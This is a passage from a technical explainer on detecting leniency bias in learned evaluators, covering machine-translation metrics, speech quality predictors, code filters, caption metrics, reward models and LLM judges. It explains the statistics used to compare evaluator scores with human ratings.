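A tester can also group outputs by something fixed before anyone rated them, such as the language pair or the system that produced them. If people give one system's outputs an average of 55 and the evaluator gives them 78, the evaluator is too lenient on that system, because the outputs were not selected for rater error. The choice of group must not depend on the ratings either. A tester who picks the system with the lowest human average is again selecting partly for rater error, though less so when each average covers many outputs.

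Group averages can hide errors that cancel out within a group, and they don't show what caused a gap. Strict or lenient raters can also shift these averages. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reports how well the average of two raters' scores predicted a third rater's average on the same segments. The typical error was 0.3 MQM points for English–German and 0.8 for Chinese–English. A subset containing fewer than 10% of the third rater's own scores gave a better prediction, so much of the difference probably came from consistent differences in strictness, which don't cancel out over many segments.

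If two people rate each output independently, a tester can use the first rating to choose the poor outputs and the second to judge the evaluator. In the example with 20 poor outputs and 10 misrated ones, the second ratings would average about 43. The perfect evaluator also gives 43, so its apparent bias disappears. This method removes the part of the gap caused by errors in the first rating, but not the part caused by weak evidence. In the two-level example, where raters make no mistakes, the second rating of a poor output is also 20, and the balanced model still averages 42.

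Loukina and colleagues explain that scoring a subset of the test set twice, with randomly chosen raters, is enough to estimate the size of the rater error and how well the evaluator predicts true scores. But the raters' errors have to be independent, because a second rating can't reveal a mistake that both raters make, such as missing the same fluent mistranslation.

Testers can avoid ratings by using outputs of known quality, such as blank lines or deliberately damaged translations. *Error Span Annotation* includes translations with part of the text replaced by random words, which guarantees a major error. A competent reader would clearly see such an error, so if an evaluator scores the damaged text as highly as the original, weak evidence can't explain the score.

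The result applies only to the kind of damage tested. Without human ratings, the exact score an output deserves is also known only at the ends of the scale. A blank line deserves the minimum, but a translation with three random words in it could deserve 30 or 50. For partial damage, the test therefore shows whether the evaluator lowers its score, but not whether it lowers it enough.

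## How do you test an evaluator by comparing score distributions across groups of inputs?

A tester can sort outputs into groups that don't depend on anyone's scores, such as the outputs of each system, and compare the evaluator's average with the human average in each group. Statisticians call these groups strata. If skewed ratings have made the evaluator lenient on poor work, the two averages should nearly agree for the best groups and move apart as quality falls. The test has seven steps:

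1. Plot how often each human score occurs in the training data.
2. Choose the groups before anyone scores the outputs.
3. Take enough outputs from the weak groups and have people rate them afresh.
4. Convert the evaluator's scores to the human scale.
5. Compare the two sets of scores in each group, with margins of error.
6. Plot the predicted averages against the human averages and fit a line.
7. Check whether the gap grows as quality falls, and where it reaches zero.

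### An invented example

Suppose a tester has people rate 300 translations from each of three systems. The numbers are made up.

| System | Human average | Predicted average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85 | 84 | −1 |
| Middling | 65 | 76 | +11 |
| Weak | 40 | 68 | +28 |

If the differences between predicted and human scores have a standard deviation of 20 within each group, the 95% margin of error for each gap is

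$$1.96\times\frac{20}{\sqrt{300}}\approx 2.3$$

The gap for the strong system could easily be due to chance, but the other two gaps could not. From the strong system to the weak one, the average human score falls by 45 points and the average predicted score falls by 16, which gives a slope of 0.36. An evaluator that matched people at every level would have a slope of 1.

Under the shrinkage formula from earlier, the slope should equal *r*, the reliability of the evidence, and the gap should be zero at *m*, the average training score. On a line fitted to the three systems, the gap is zero at about 83. An evaluator with the same slope but an average training score of 50 would overrate the weak system by only 6 points and underrate the strong one by more than 20. Unreliable evidence alone can therefore make the gap grow as quality falls. The sign of skew is that the gap disappears near the top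 of the scale, close to the average in the training plot.

This reasoning assumes that the evidence is equally reliable in every group and that the evaluator doesn't detect which group an input belongs to. If it has learned a typical score for one system's style, as COMET did for contest years, that system may not fit the line.

An ordinary test set can hide the whole pattern. If 80% of its translations come from the strong system, 15% from the middling one and 5% from the weak one, the overall gap is

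$$0.80(-1)+0.15(11)+0.05(28)=2.25$$

With 300 translations in total, only 15 would come from the weak system, and the margin of error would be about 2.4, so the tester could not rule out a gap of zero. An overall figure can also mean little. In a real test of summaries, reported in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the typical expert gave top marks for fluency to 86% of 1,600 summaries. A judge that gave every summary top marks without reading it would therefore agree with the experts 86% of the time.

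### Choosing the groups

The training plot should show the scores the model learned from, after any rescaling or clipping. Each language pair needs its own plot because average scores differ so much between pairs.

Grouping outputs by system strength is the most direct way to form groups that differ in quality, but contest entries rarely include very weak systems. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) therefore added poor and mediocre translations to the WMT test set. For the next edition, *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) took copies of their translation models at different points in training, when their quality differed, and checked the order of quality by reading a small sample.

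Their systems and the contest entries together covered the full range for Japanese–Chinese, but for English–German and English–Spanish there may have been what they call a "missing middle" between their best system and the entries. Skew should do the most harm in that middle, where translations show signs of both good and poor quality. xCOMET gave very low scores to the output of the weakest systems, so a test that compared only excellent translations with near-gibberish could miss an evaluator's leniency toward plausible but faulty ones.

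Each level of strength should include several systems, since an evaluator may favour one system's style. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) reports preliminary evidence that an evaluator's error rates differ between systems, and argues that researchers need to estimate them for each system separately. The paper makes the same argument about subject matter, so dividing translations by subject and length is also worthwhile.

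Grouping inputs by their human scores would produce the false gap described earlier. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) sorts translations into 250 groups by MQM score, but it does this to find where an evaluator ranks translations accurately, not to measure leniency.

**Deliberate damage.** A tester can also create the groups. For *XQ-MEval* (2026), researchers took 102 English sentences with good translations into nine languages and had GPT-4o insert major errors, such as an omission or a phrase left in English. Native speakers rejected the unsuitable ones. The researchers then combined the rest to make translations with one to five errors. Translations with the same number of errors should get the same MQM score, whatever the language. The evaluators' scores differed a good deal (here out of 100):

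| Target language | COMET, one error | COMET, five errors | xCOMET, one error | xCOMET, five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87 | 64 | 91 | 55 |
| Chinese | 90 | 75 | 83 | 38 |
| Sinhala | 93 | 80 | 70 | 20 |

For most of the nine evaluators in the study, the score differences between languages grew as errors accumulated. But skewed ratings do not explain the order of the languages very well. English–German ratings are higher on average than English–Chinese ones, so skew alone should make an evaluator more lenient on bad German translations than on bad Chinese ones. xCOMET fits this prediction, but COMET is stricter on the German translations.

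An evaluator that sees the reference can also find errors more easily in damaged translations than in real ones, because each damaged translation is an edited copy of the reference. The annotators pointed out that five unrelated major errors in one sentence may look unnatural.

### Collecting new ratings

The test needs ratings that the evaluator has not trained on, with about as many for weak groups as for strong ones. The number of ratings needed depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 62 translations per group, and a margin of 1 point requires more than 1,500. Sentences from the same document tend to share problems, so the tester should calculate the margin by resampling whole documents.

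The systems should translate the same texts, and each rater should score a random mix of the translations without knowing which system produced each one. If one team rated the weak systems and another the strong ones, a difference in strictness between the teams would look like bias in the evaluator.

Running the evaluator on more translations can't replace human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) explain in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias. In the invented example, the evaluator would put the strong system about 16 points ahead of the weak one even after scoring a million translations.

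Automatic scores can make a small set of ratings go further, however. In its simplest form, the method that Gao and colleagues use estimates a group's human average, μ, from *L* rated translations and *U* unrated ones:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}(f-y)$$

Here *f* is the predicted score and *y* the human one. The second term is the gap, so the estimate for the weak system is 68 − 28 = 40. The full method estimates the difference between two systems, and multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen to reduce random error. The share of human ratings it saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and predicted score differences. The rated translations have to be a random sample of the group. If the tester picks the ones that look worst, the correction will be wrong.

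### Putting both scores on one scale

Some developers only rescale the human scores that their evaluator learns from, for instance by dividing by 100, and the tester can reverse this. Clipping is harder to deal with because it discards information.

If there is no known conversion, the tester can fit a curve that gives the average human score for each evaluator score. The curve should be fitted to rated translations outside the test groups. Fitting one curve to all the test groups together would make the overall gap zero, which would hide leniency on the weak groups or make the evaluator look strict on the strong ones. Fitting a separate curve to each group would remove every gap.

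Even with separate data, the mix of translations affects the curve. In the earlier example with the warning sign, a curve fitted to data with only 10% poor translations would convert the balanced model's scores of 34 and 76 to 68 and 88, the same scores the model with skewed training gave. A curve fitted to a balanced mix would likewise make the skewed model look balanced. It is therefore better to reverse a known rescaling, when possible, than to fit a curve. A tester who has to fit a curve should report the mix of quality in the data used to fit it, because the result depends on both the evaluator and the curve.

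### A test on real translations

For a real case, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, compared xCOMET's scores with MQM ratings for 15 systems that translated Chinese into English in the 2023 WMT contest. They had 1,177 rated segments per system and converted xCOMET's scores to MQM with a curve fitted to all the systems at once. Their method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the evaluator's score rises. These are four of the systems, with scores closer to zero being better:

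| System | Human average | xCOMET average, converted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT (best of 15) | −2.1 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.8 | −3.8 | 0.0 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.4 | −4.9 | +0.5 |
| NLLB-Greedy (worst of 15) | −6.6 | −4.6 | +2.0 |

A line through all 15 systems has a slope of about 0.48. Translations with the same xCOMET score also had different average human scores depending on the system. At an xCOMET score of 0.7, the average human score was −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy.

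To see how much of this could be chance, von Däniken and colleagues repeatedly split one system's ratings into random halves and treated each half as a separate system. The highest and lowest gaps for xCOMET differed by at most 0.68 points for any system they split, compared with 2.82 points between the real systems. For English–German, which had only 460 rated segments per system, the gaps differed by up to 2.44 points between random halves and 2.83 between real systems, so chance could explain much of that result.

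Skewed ratings would produce the Chinese–English pattern, but other causes could too. The curve came from the same ratings as the test, so shrinkage alone would cause some of the flattening. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a large language model to find errors instead of training on thousands of ratings, also shows the pattern, though more weakly, with a slope of about 0.66.

The type of system may also matter. xCOMET overrated both NLLB systems in all three language pairs, so something in their output may raise its scores. The weakest English–German system, AIRC, had a human average of −14.2 but a gap of only 0.6, smaller than either NLLB system's. Perhaps its errors were easier to recognise.

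*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar narrowing. Nine systems' average scores spanned about 12% of the scale when humans rated them, but only 5.6% with CometKiwi and 3.4% with the reference-free version of MetricX-24. These percentages can't give a slope without the same conversion as any other scores, because an evaluator may never use part of its nominal scale.

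### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups of scores can have the same average and still differ in other ways, so step 5 should also compare quantiles and the share of scores below any cutoff that people plan to use. Suppose the weak system's human and predicted scores both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 25 and 10. Then a tenth of the human scores fall below 8, and a tenth of the predicted scores fall below 55. Part of that 47-point difference comes from leniency, and part comes from the narrower spread that even a calibrated evaluator's scores would have.

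Two standard measures summarise the difference between distributions in one number. Let *F*<sub>h</sub>(*x*) be the share of human scores at or below *x*, and *F*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) the same for predictions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, *D*, is the largest difference between these shares at any score. The Wasserstein distance, *W*, adds up the differences along the whole scale:

$$D=\max_x\,|F_p(x)-F_h(x)|,\qquad W=\int |F_p(x)-F_h(x)|\,dx$$

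*W* is also the average distance, in points, that the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. *D* doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If every human score were 40 and every prediction 68, *D* would be 1 and *W* would be 28. If every prediction were 98 instead, *D* would still be 1, but *W* would be 58.

Neither measure shows whether the evaluator is too lenient or too strict, because both use absolute values. For the weak system, *D* is about 0.63 and *W* about 28. An evaluator whose predictions averaged 12 instead of 68, with the same spread, would get the same two values despite being 28 points too strict. Without the absolute value, the integral of *F*<sub>h</sub> − *F*<sub>p</sub> is the predicted average minus the human average, which is +28 for the weak system. The tester therefore has to report this difference alongside either distance.

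SciPy's *wasserstein_distance* returns only a distance, while *ks_2samp* also returns the score at which the two distributions differ most and the sign of the difference there. The difference may have the opposite sign at other scores.

A tester needs both the average signed gap, which measures leniency, and the average absolute error, which measures inaccuracy but doesn't show its direction. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the judge Grok 4.3 made large errors in both directions that mostly cancelled out, so its signed average was close to zero even though its individual scores were unreliable.

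A distance also needs a baseline, since even two random samples of human scores differ a little. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared people's survey answers with answers that language models generated in their place. On one questionnaire, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.05 between two random halves of the human data and 0.19 between the human and generated answers. Splitting the human ratings in each group into random halves would give an evaluator test the same kind of baseline.

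Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, pair the Wasserstein distance with a ratio that compares the range of quality the judge distinguishes with the range human raters distinguish. They calculate both from a statistical model's quality estimates, not from raw scores. A large distance with a ratio near 1 suggests that the judge is more lenient or stricter than the human raters by a similar amount at all quality levels. A ratio far from 1 suggests that the judge stretches or compresses differences in quality.

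Even a distance of zero between the evaluator's score distribution and the human one wouldn't show that the evaluator works. Randomly shuffled human scores, used as predictions, would have exactly the same distribution as the originals. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that similar distributions do not show that two judges agree on individual responses.

### Ruling out other causes

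Several other problems can produce a gap, but most of them leave a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed ratings | Gap grows as quality falls and vanishes near the training average | Retrain on a different mix of scores |
| Uniform offset | Similar gap in every group, slope near 1 | Subtract the average gap and see what remains |
| Stricter or more lenient raters | Often a similar gap in every group | Have the new raters rescore some training translations |
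| Unfamiliar subject | Gap depends on the subject | Compare strong and weak systems within each subject |
| Missing type of failure | Large gap for one kind of error | Add that error to good translations |

Differences between raters are the hardest of these explanations to rule out from the pattern alone. If the raters who supplied the training data were especially lenient toward bad translations, an evaluator that copied them would exceed stricter raters' scores by more as translations got worse. Having the stricter raters rescore some of the training translations would reveal this leniency, as long as the sample includes weak ones.

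When the hardest texts are also the least familiar to the evaluator, the effect of unfamiliarity can look like the effect of skewed ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Human scores were 56.7 points lower for passages with catastrophic translations than for the others, while COMET's average fell by only 4.8%. Skewed ratings may have contributed, but COMET was also probably trained on few ratings of anything like ancient medical Greek. Singling out the catastrophic passages also makes the difference look larger than it would between groups chosen in advance.

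Blank output is one type of failure that may be missing from the human ratings. Knowles and colleagues paired a small set of sources with empty translations and found that MetricX-24 and xCOMET gave the empty translations middling to high scores. Rebalancing the ratings can't fix this if they include no blank translations to upweight, but adding a few with the lowest score might.

The decisive check for skew is to retrain the evaluator on a different mix of scores and see whether the gap changes. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues retrained COMET this way but did not compare the new predictions with human scores for weak and strong systems separately. A fuller test would train two versions of the same evaluator on equal numbers of translations, one with the original mix of scores and one with a more even mix, and put both through steps 3 to 7.

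The tester should even out the scores within each language pair. Deleting high scores from the whole dataset would remove the most translations from the pairs with the highest averages, so a change in the gap could come from the new mix of languages. Training each version from several random starts would show how much the gap varies by chance. Both versions also need the same conversion to the human scale, because fitting a separate curve for each could cancel the difference the test is meant to measure.

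If skew caused the gap, the version trained on the more even mix should overrate the weak system by less than 28 points, and it should stop overrating at a lower score. It will probably also score the strong system too low. If the gap for the weak system stays at 28, the mix of scores is not the cause.

### Which decisions the gap affects

Overrating poor outputs matters most when scores are compared with a cutoff. Suppose a company sends every translation with a score below 60 to a human editor. With the bell curves assumed above, people would score 79% of the weak system's translations below 60, but the evaluator would score only 21% that low. Raising the cutoff to 76 would send 79% of the weak system's translations to the editor. If the strong system's predictions have the same spread, the higher cutoff would also send 21% of its translations, most of which probably don't need editing.

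The evaluator can also distort comparisons between groups. Here it shows a difference of 16 points between the strong and weak systems instead of 45, so a company that would pay for the strong system only if it were at least 20 points better would turn it down. The evaluator still ranks the systems correctly in this example, but when gaps differ between systems of similar quality, the order can change. In von Däniken and colleagues' Chinese–English data, NLLB-Greedy was 15th in the human ranking but 12th in xCOMET's, while ONLINE-M fell from 12th to 15th.

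Comparisons between languages are at least as risky. In XQ-MEval, Sinhala translations with five major errors got an average COMET score of 79.6, almost the same as the 80.4 for French translations with only two major errors.

Rankings within a group are safer, because a distortion that preserves order doesn't change them, however severe it is, unless rounding the compressed scores creates ties. Such a distortion therefore matters little to a developer choosing among several translations by one system. Choosing among translations by different systems is riskier, because each system's scores may be distorted by a different amount.

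## Does the same bias appear in evaluators of speech, code and chatbot answers?

Evaluators in several other fields also overrate poor work, and researchers often blame a shortage of bad examples in the training data. But they have rarely tested that explanation separately from others, and in some fields most ratings aren't high.

### Speech and singing

Researchers usually judge synthetic speech by its mean opinion score (MOS), the average of several listeners' ratings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Listening tests are slow, so they also train models to predict the MOS from a recording.

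Singing offers the closest parallel to translation. Shi, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Pitch-and-Spectrum-Aware Singing Quality Assessment with Bias Correction and Model Fusion*, trained predictors on 2,000 recordings of synthetic and natural singing. Most of the recordings had a MOS above 3, and few had a low one. Shi and colleagues hypothesised that this imbalance makes predictions less accurate for the rare scores, so they added a correction branch that adjusts the original prediction ŷ:

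$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\hat{y}+b_{\text{add}} & \text{if } \hat{y}>\alpha\\ \hat{y} & \text{if } \beta<\hat{y}<\alpha\\ \hat{y}-b_{\text{sub}} & \text{if } \hat{y}<\beta\end{cases}$$

The cutoffs α and β separate high, middling and low predictions, and two small extra layers calculate the adjustments *b* for each recording. Shi and colleagues trained only these layers.

For one predictor, the correction greatly reduced the mean squared error on low-rated recordings. Where the MOS was between 1.75 and 2, it fell by more than 1. The paper doesn't report whether the original predictions were too high or too low, but at least some in this range must have been more than a point too high. The mean squared error was above 1 before the correction, and a prediction on the 1-to-5 scale can't be a full point too low when the MOS is below 2.

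Shrinkage would cause such errors even with balanced ratings, and Shi and colleagues did not retrain the model on a different mix of ratings, so skew is only a proposed cause for singing.

However, the correction raised the same predictor's error over all recordings from 0.344 to 0.374, and it also raised the error for three of the other four predictors. The fifth predictor's error apparently fell from 0.966 to 0.477, but seven of the eight results for that corrected model are identical to those for an uncorrected model with a different encoder, so the figures may be a copying mistake. The branch also relies on the predicted score, so a poor recording that the model rates as decent never has its score reduced.

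Ratings of ordinary speech are often less lopsided. In BVCC, a collection of ratings for 187 speech systems, men's ratings average 2.99 and women's 2.89, according to *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In another dataset, *QualiSpeech* (2025), the most common naturalness rating is 2. A model trained on such scores should be about as likely to underrate good speech as to overrate bad speech. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) reports that every team in a contest based on BVCC predicted ratings of low-quality speech well, and that ratings of middling and high-quality speech were harder to predict.

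Some speech evaluators hardly separate good speech from bad. *ProxyMOS* (2026) shows three whose raw scores stay within a narrow range, and attributes their near-zero correlations with human scores to this narrow range. But compressing all the scores by the same factor doesn't change a correlation. The range is probably narrow because the models can't tell good speech from bad, and a model that can't do this tends to predict close to the average score in its training data.

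The choice of listeners can also produce a gap that grows as quality falls. Ren, Lin and colleagues found that men rated the worst recordings 0.17 points higher than women did, but the best ones only 0.03 points higher. A model trained on men's ratings would seem lenient on poor speech when compared with women's ratings, whatever the label distribution. A standard model trained on ratings averaged across all listeners came closer to the men's ratings, although the average recording had more female raters. Shrinkage may be part of the reason, since it raises the predicted scores of poor speech toward the men's higher ratings.

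### How the rest of the test changes a rating

A listener's rating also depends on the other recordings in the test. Listeners tend to use the whole scale even if every recording is good, which researchers call range-equalising bias. To measure this bias, Cooper and Yamagishi ranked BVCC's 187 systems by their original ratings, then ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11.

Five of the top 11 were sets of recordings of real human speech. None of the selected samples from these 11 received a 1 in the original test, but new listeners who heard only these 11 gave many 1s. The lowest-ranked system lost 1.28 points, while the largest gain for any system in the new tests was 0.15. Each system had about 304 ratings in the original test, so chance can't explain a drop of that size.

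The listeners didn't spread their ratings evenly, however. High ratings were still the most common, so people kept some sense of absolute quality.

The same effect may explain why ratings of one well-known speech system, Tacotron 2, fell over time. Its MOS was 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. These tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but competing systems had also improved.

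A label distribution can therefore look balanced even when none of the rated outputs are bad. If a developer added the 11-system test to an evaluator's training data, it would add many ratings of 1 but no really bad speech. The evaluator would learn to give some good speech low scores, but it would not learn what barely intelligible speech sounds like.

### Filtering code

*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes how ByteDance filtered GitHub files before training its code models on them. The training scores for the filter came from a large language model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which rated 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for qualities such as readability and reusability. ByteDance then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores by minimizing squared error, and used it to discard roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files.

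The team noticed that some scores were much more common than others and that this could make the filter's accuracy uneven. It therefore calculated the mean absolute error on 1,178 test files in two ways:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_j-y_j|,\qquad \text{cMAE}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=0}^{10}\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i}|\hat{y}_j-i|$$

*C<sub>i</sub>* is the group of files with a true score of *i*. The first formula weights every file equally, and the second weights every score level equally. The results were 0.91 and 1.37, so the filter tends to be less accurate at score levels with fewer files.

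Both formulas use absolute values, so they don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. They also don't show which levels had the largest errors. A single level could account for the whole difference. If ten levels had an average error of 0.91, an error of about 6 at the eleventh would raise the average to 1.37.

The bias is most likely to appear at a score of 0, which is reserved for files that are mostly data or settings, or that a program generated. The team says the filter had trouble identifying these files. Any error at this level is an overestimate because predictions can't go below 0. That would be true with any label distribution, and the team did not train a second filter on an even mix of scores for comparison. The errors also measure how well the small model copies DeepSeek, not whether it is more lenient than people.

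The filter discards a fixed share of the files, so only their ranking matters. Overrating all the weak files by the same amount would do no harm, but a file full of raw data would probably stay in the training set if it scored 6.

### Image captions, where low scores are common

Caption ratings contain far more bad examples than translation ratings do. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the human ratings that researchers use to train and test caption evaluators. The lowest possible score made up 24% to 28% of four test sets, 58% and 88% of two others, and 15% to 27% of the three training sets. Most of the captions with this score don't belong to the image.

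Evaluators recognise such captions easily. Given one caption with the lowest score and one with a higher score, recent evaluators put them in the right order about 96% of the time. This probability is called the AUC. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed that it supplies most of an evaluator's reported agreement with people, by splitting Kendall's τ into two parts:

$$\tau = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)+w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_{\text{above}}$$

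The first part measures how well the evaluator detects the lowest-scored captions, and the second measures how well it ranks the rest. The weights depend only on the test set. With five possible scores and 24% of ratings at the lowest, *w*<sub>det</sub> is about 0.46, so an AUC of 0.96 contributes about 0.42 to τ. On the Polaris test set, detection accounted for about 70% of the best evaluator's τ.

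These results don't test the skew explanation, because AUC and τ depend only on the order of the scores. They do suggest that collecting more low ratings may not be enough. If nearly all the low ratings go to captions of the wrong image, an evaluator will learn little from them about captions that otherwise fit the image but give the wrong number of people.

The audit also found that about two-thirds of the ratings in the Polaris test set were in another collection's training set. This overlap could hide leniency, because an evaluator that has memorised a caption's low rating will score that caption low even if it would overrate a similar one. When Zhang, Li and colleagues retrained one evaluator without the duplicates, its τ on the Polaris test fell from 0.613 to 0.576.

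### Reward models that learn from pairs

Developers train chatbots with the help of reward models, which score possible answers. People usually don't rate those answers on a scale. They choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

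$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model on pairwise comparisons constrains only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a question changes nothing. For example, scores of 5 and 3 give the first answer an 88% probability of being preferred, and so do scores of −1 and −3. Pairwise data also have no absolute label distribution, because half of the answers win and half lose however good they are. A reward model's scores must be converted to a human scale before we can say that it overrates an answer.

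Pairwise data can still lack clearly bad answers. If both answers in every pair come from strong chatbots, most of the losing answers are decent, and the reward model never learns how much lower a terrible one should score. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn only crude distinctions.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared several preference datasets by scoring their answers with a separate reward model. In some, including the widely used UltraFeedback, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers varied more, and more pairs had a clear winner. But a large gap doesn't prove that the rejected answer was bad, since an excellent answer can outscore a decent one by just as much.

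Reward models favour some kinds of poor answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges disagreed with people more than half the time about answers that were vague or full of jargon. The paper traced such preferences to features of the chosen and rejected answers in the training pairs. Further training on pairs designed to break the link between these features and the chosen answers reduced the average disagreement by 6.9%, which supports that explanation. The cause here is a shortcut, like the quotation marks in the translated software manuals, rather than skewed scores.

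### Scoring the steps of a solution

Skewed labels also appear in process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually to a mathematical problem. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a large collection of labelled steps, are correct, but only 14.2% of its full solutions are. One wrong step makes a solution wrong, so even failed solutions contain many correct steps.

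Such a mix can change whether a model accepts an ambiguous step. For example, a warning sign might appear in 60% of wrong steps and 30% of correct ones. If half of all steps are wrong, 67% of the steps with the sign are wrong, so a calibrated model would reject them. With PRM800K's mix, only 42% of the steps with the sign are wrong, so the model would accept them.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) tested several models on 2,995 solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted errors:

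| Model | Type | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | Process reward model | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| MathShepherd | Process reward model | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| o3-mini | Prompted | 82.6% | 69.0% |

Most of these models accept too many wrong steps. On a similar test, *PRMBench* (2025), two process reward models accurately judged over 95% of correct steps but an average of only 17% of wrong ones.

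The Qwen model was trained on PRM800K, so its leniency fits the explanation. But Skywork's model started from the same math model as Qwen's and errs strongly toward rejection, so leniency isn't inevitable. GPT-4o and o3-mini also lean toward acceptance, although they are general models that were only given a prompt.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% by training on pairs of steps instead of single labels, adding many artificial wrong steps and starting with easier comparisons. Because they made these changes together, the improvement doesn't show how much of the original leniency came from the skew.

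They also proved why accepting wrong work is so harmful when a developer generates many solutions and keeps the one that scores best. Suppose a share *p* of the solutions is right, and a checker accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of solutions grows, the chance that the selected one is right approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If 30% of solutions are right and the checker accepts half of the wrong ones, an accepted solution has at most a 46% chance of being right, no matter how many solutions the developer generates. A checker that rejects some right solutions but never accepts a wrong one only makes the search longer.

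Process reward models can also be too optimistic for a reason unrelated to skew. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, interpreted each step's score as the probability that a language model would reach the right answer from there. When they had language models continue from the step many times, the scores tended to be higher than the actual success rates, especially for weaker models and harder problems. But a process reward model gives a step the same score whichever language model will continue from it. If a strong one would succeed 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, no single score can be right for both. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, also describe process reward models as often overestimating success.

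Robotics provides a partial test of whether examples of failure help. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot reward models are too generous because their training data consist mostly of successful attempts. In one of their videos, a robot lifts a lid as instructed but knocks it into a bowl, and all three reward models they tested gave it high scores. They then added examples of failure to the prompt of one model, which runs on GPT-5. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of failures improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The experiment shows that examples of failure are useful, but it did not change the mix of training data, and it measured rankings rather than how much the scores were inflated.

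### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade answers directly. They fine-tune some of these judges on scored examples and can choose how many examples have each score. Prometheus, an early open judge from 2023, was fine-tuned on a set with equal numbers of each score, so skew in that set can't explain any leniency in its grades.

Most judges, however, are general models prompted to evaluate outputs. Their developers seldom disclose which human ratings, if any, they used in training, so there is little basis for blaming skewed ratings when these judges are lenient.

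Many of these evaluators also overrate poor outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The feedback came from language models, and experts had checked the feedback from six of those models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could miss most of them and still usually agree with the experts. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones agrees with the experts 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would reach by accepting every comment.

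A judge's errors can inflate a system's results even if the judge has no particular preference for high scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the share of answers that a judge calls correct. If a share θ really is correct, and the judge recognises a share *q*₁ of correct answers and *q*₀ of incorrect ones, the expected result is

$$\hat{p}=q_1\,\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

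When θ, the share of correct answers, is low, most of the judge's mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, so its estimate of θ is too high. When θ is high, it mostly errs by rejecting right answers, and the estimate is too low. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 75% of the answers are correct. For a judge like the ones in Jain and colleagues' study, which accepts 75% of invalid comments and rejects 4% of valid ones, they cancel out at about 95%. Five of the six systems that the experts checked were below that level, so such a judge would overestimate them. The weakest, with 86.5% valid comments, would appear to have 93%.

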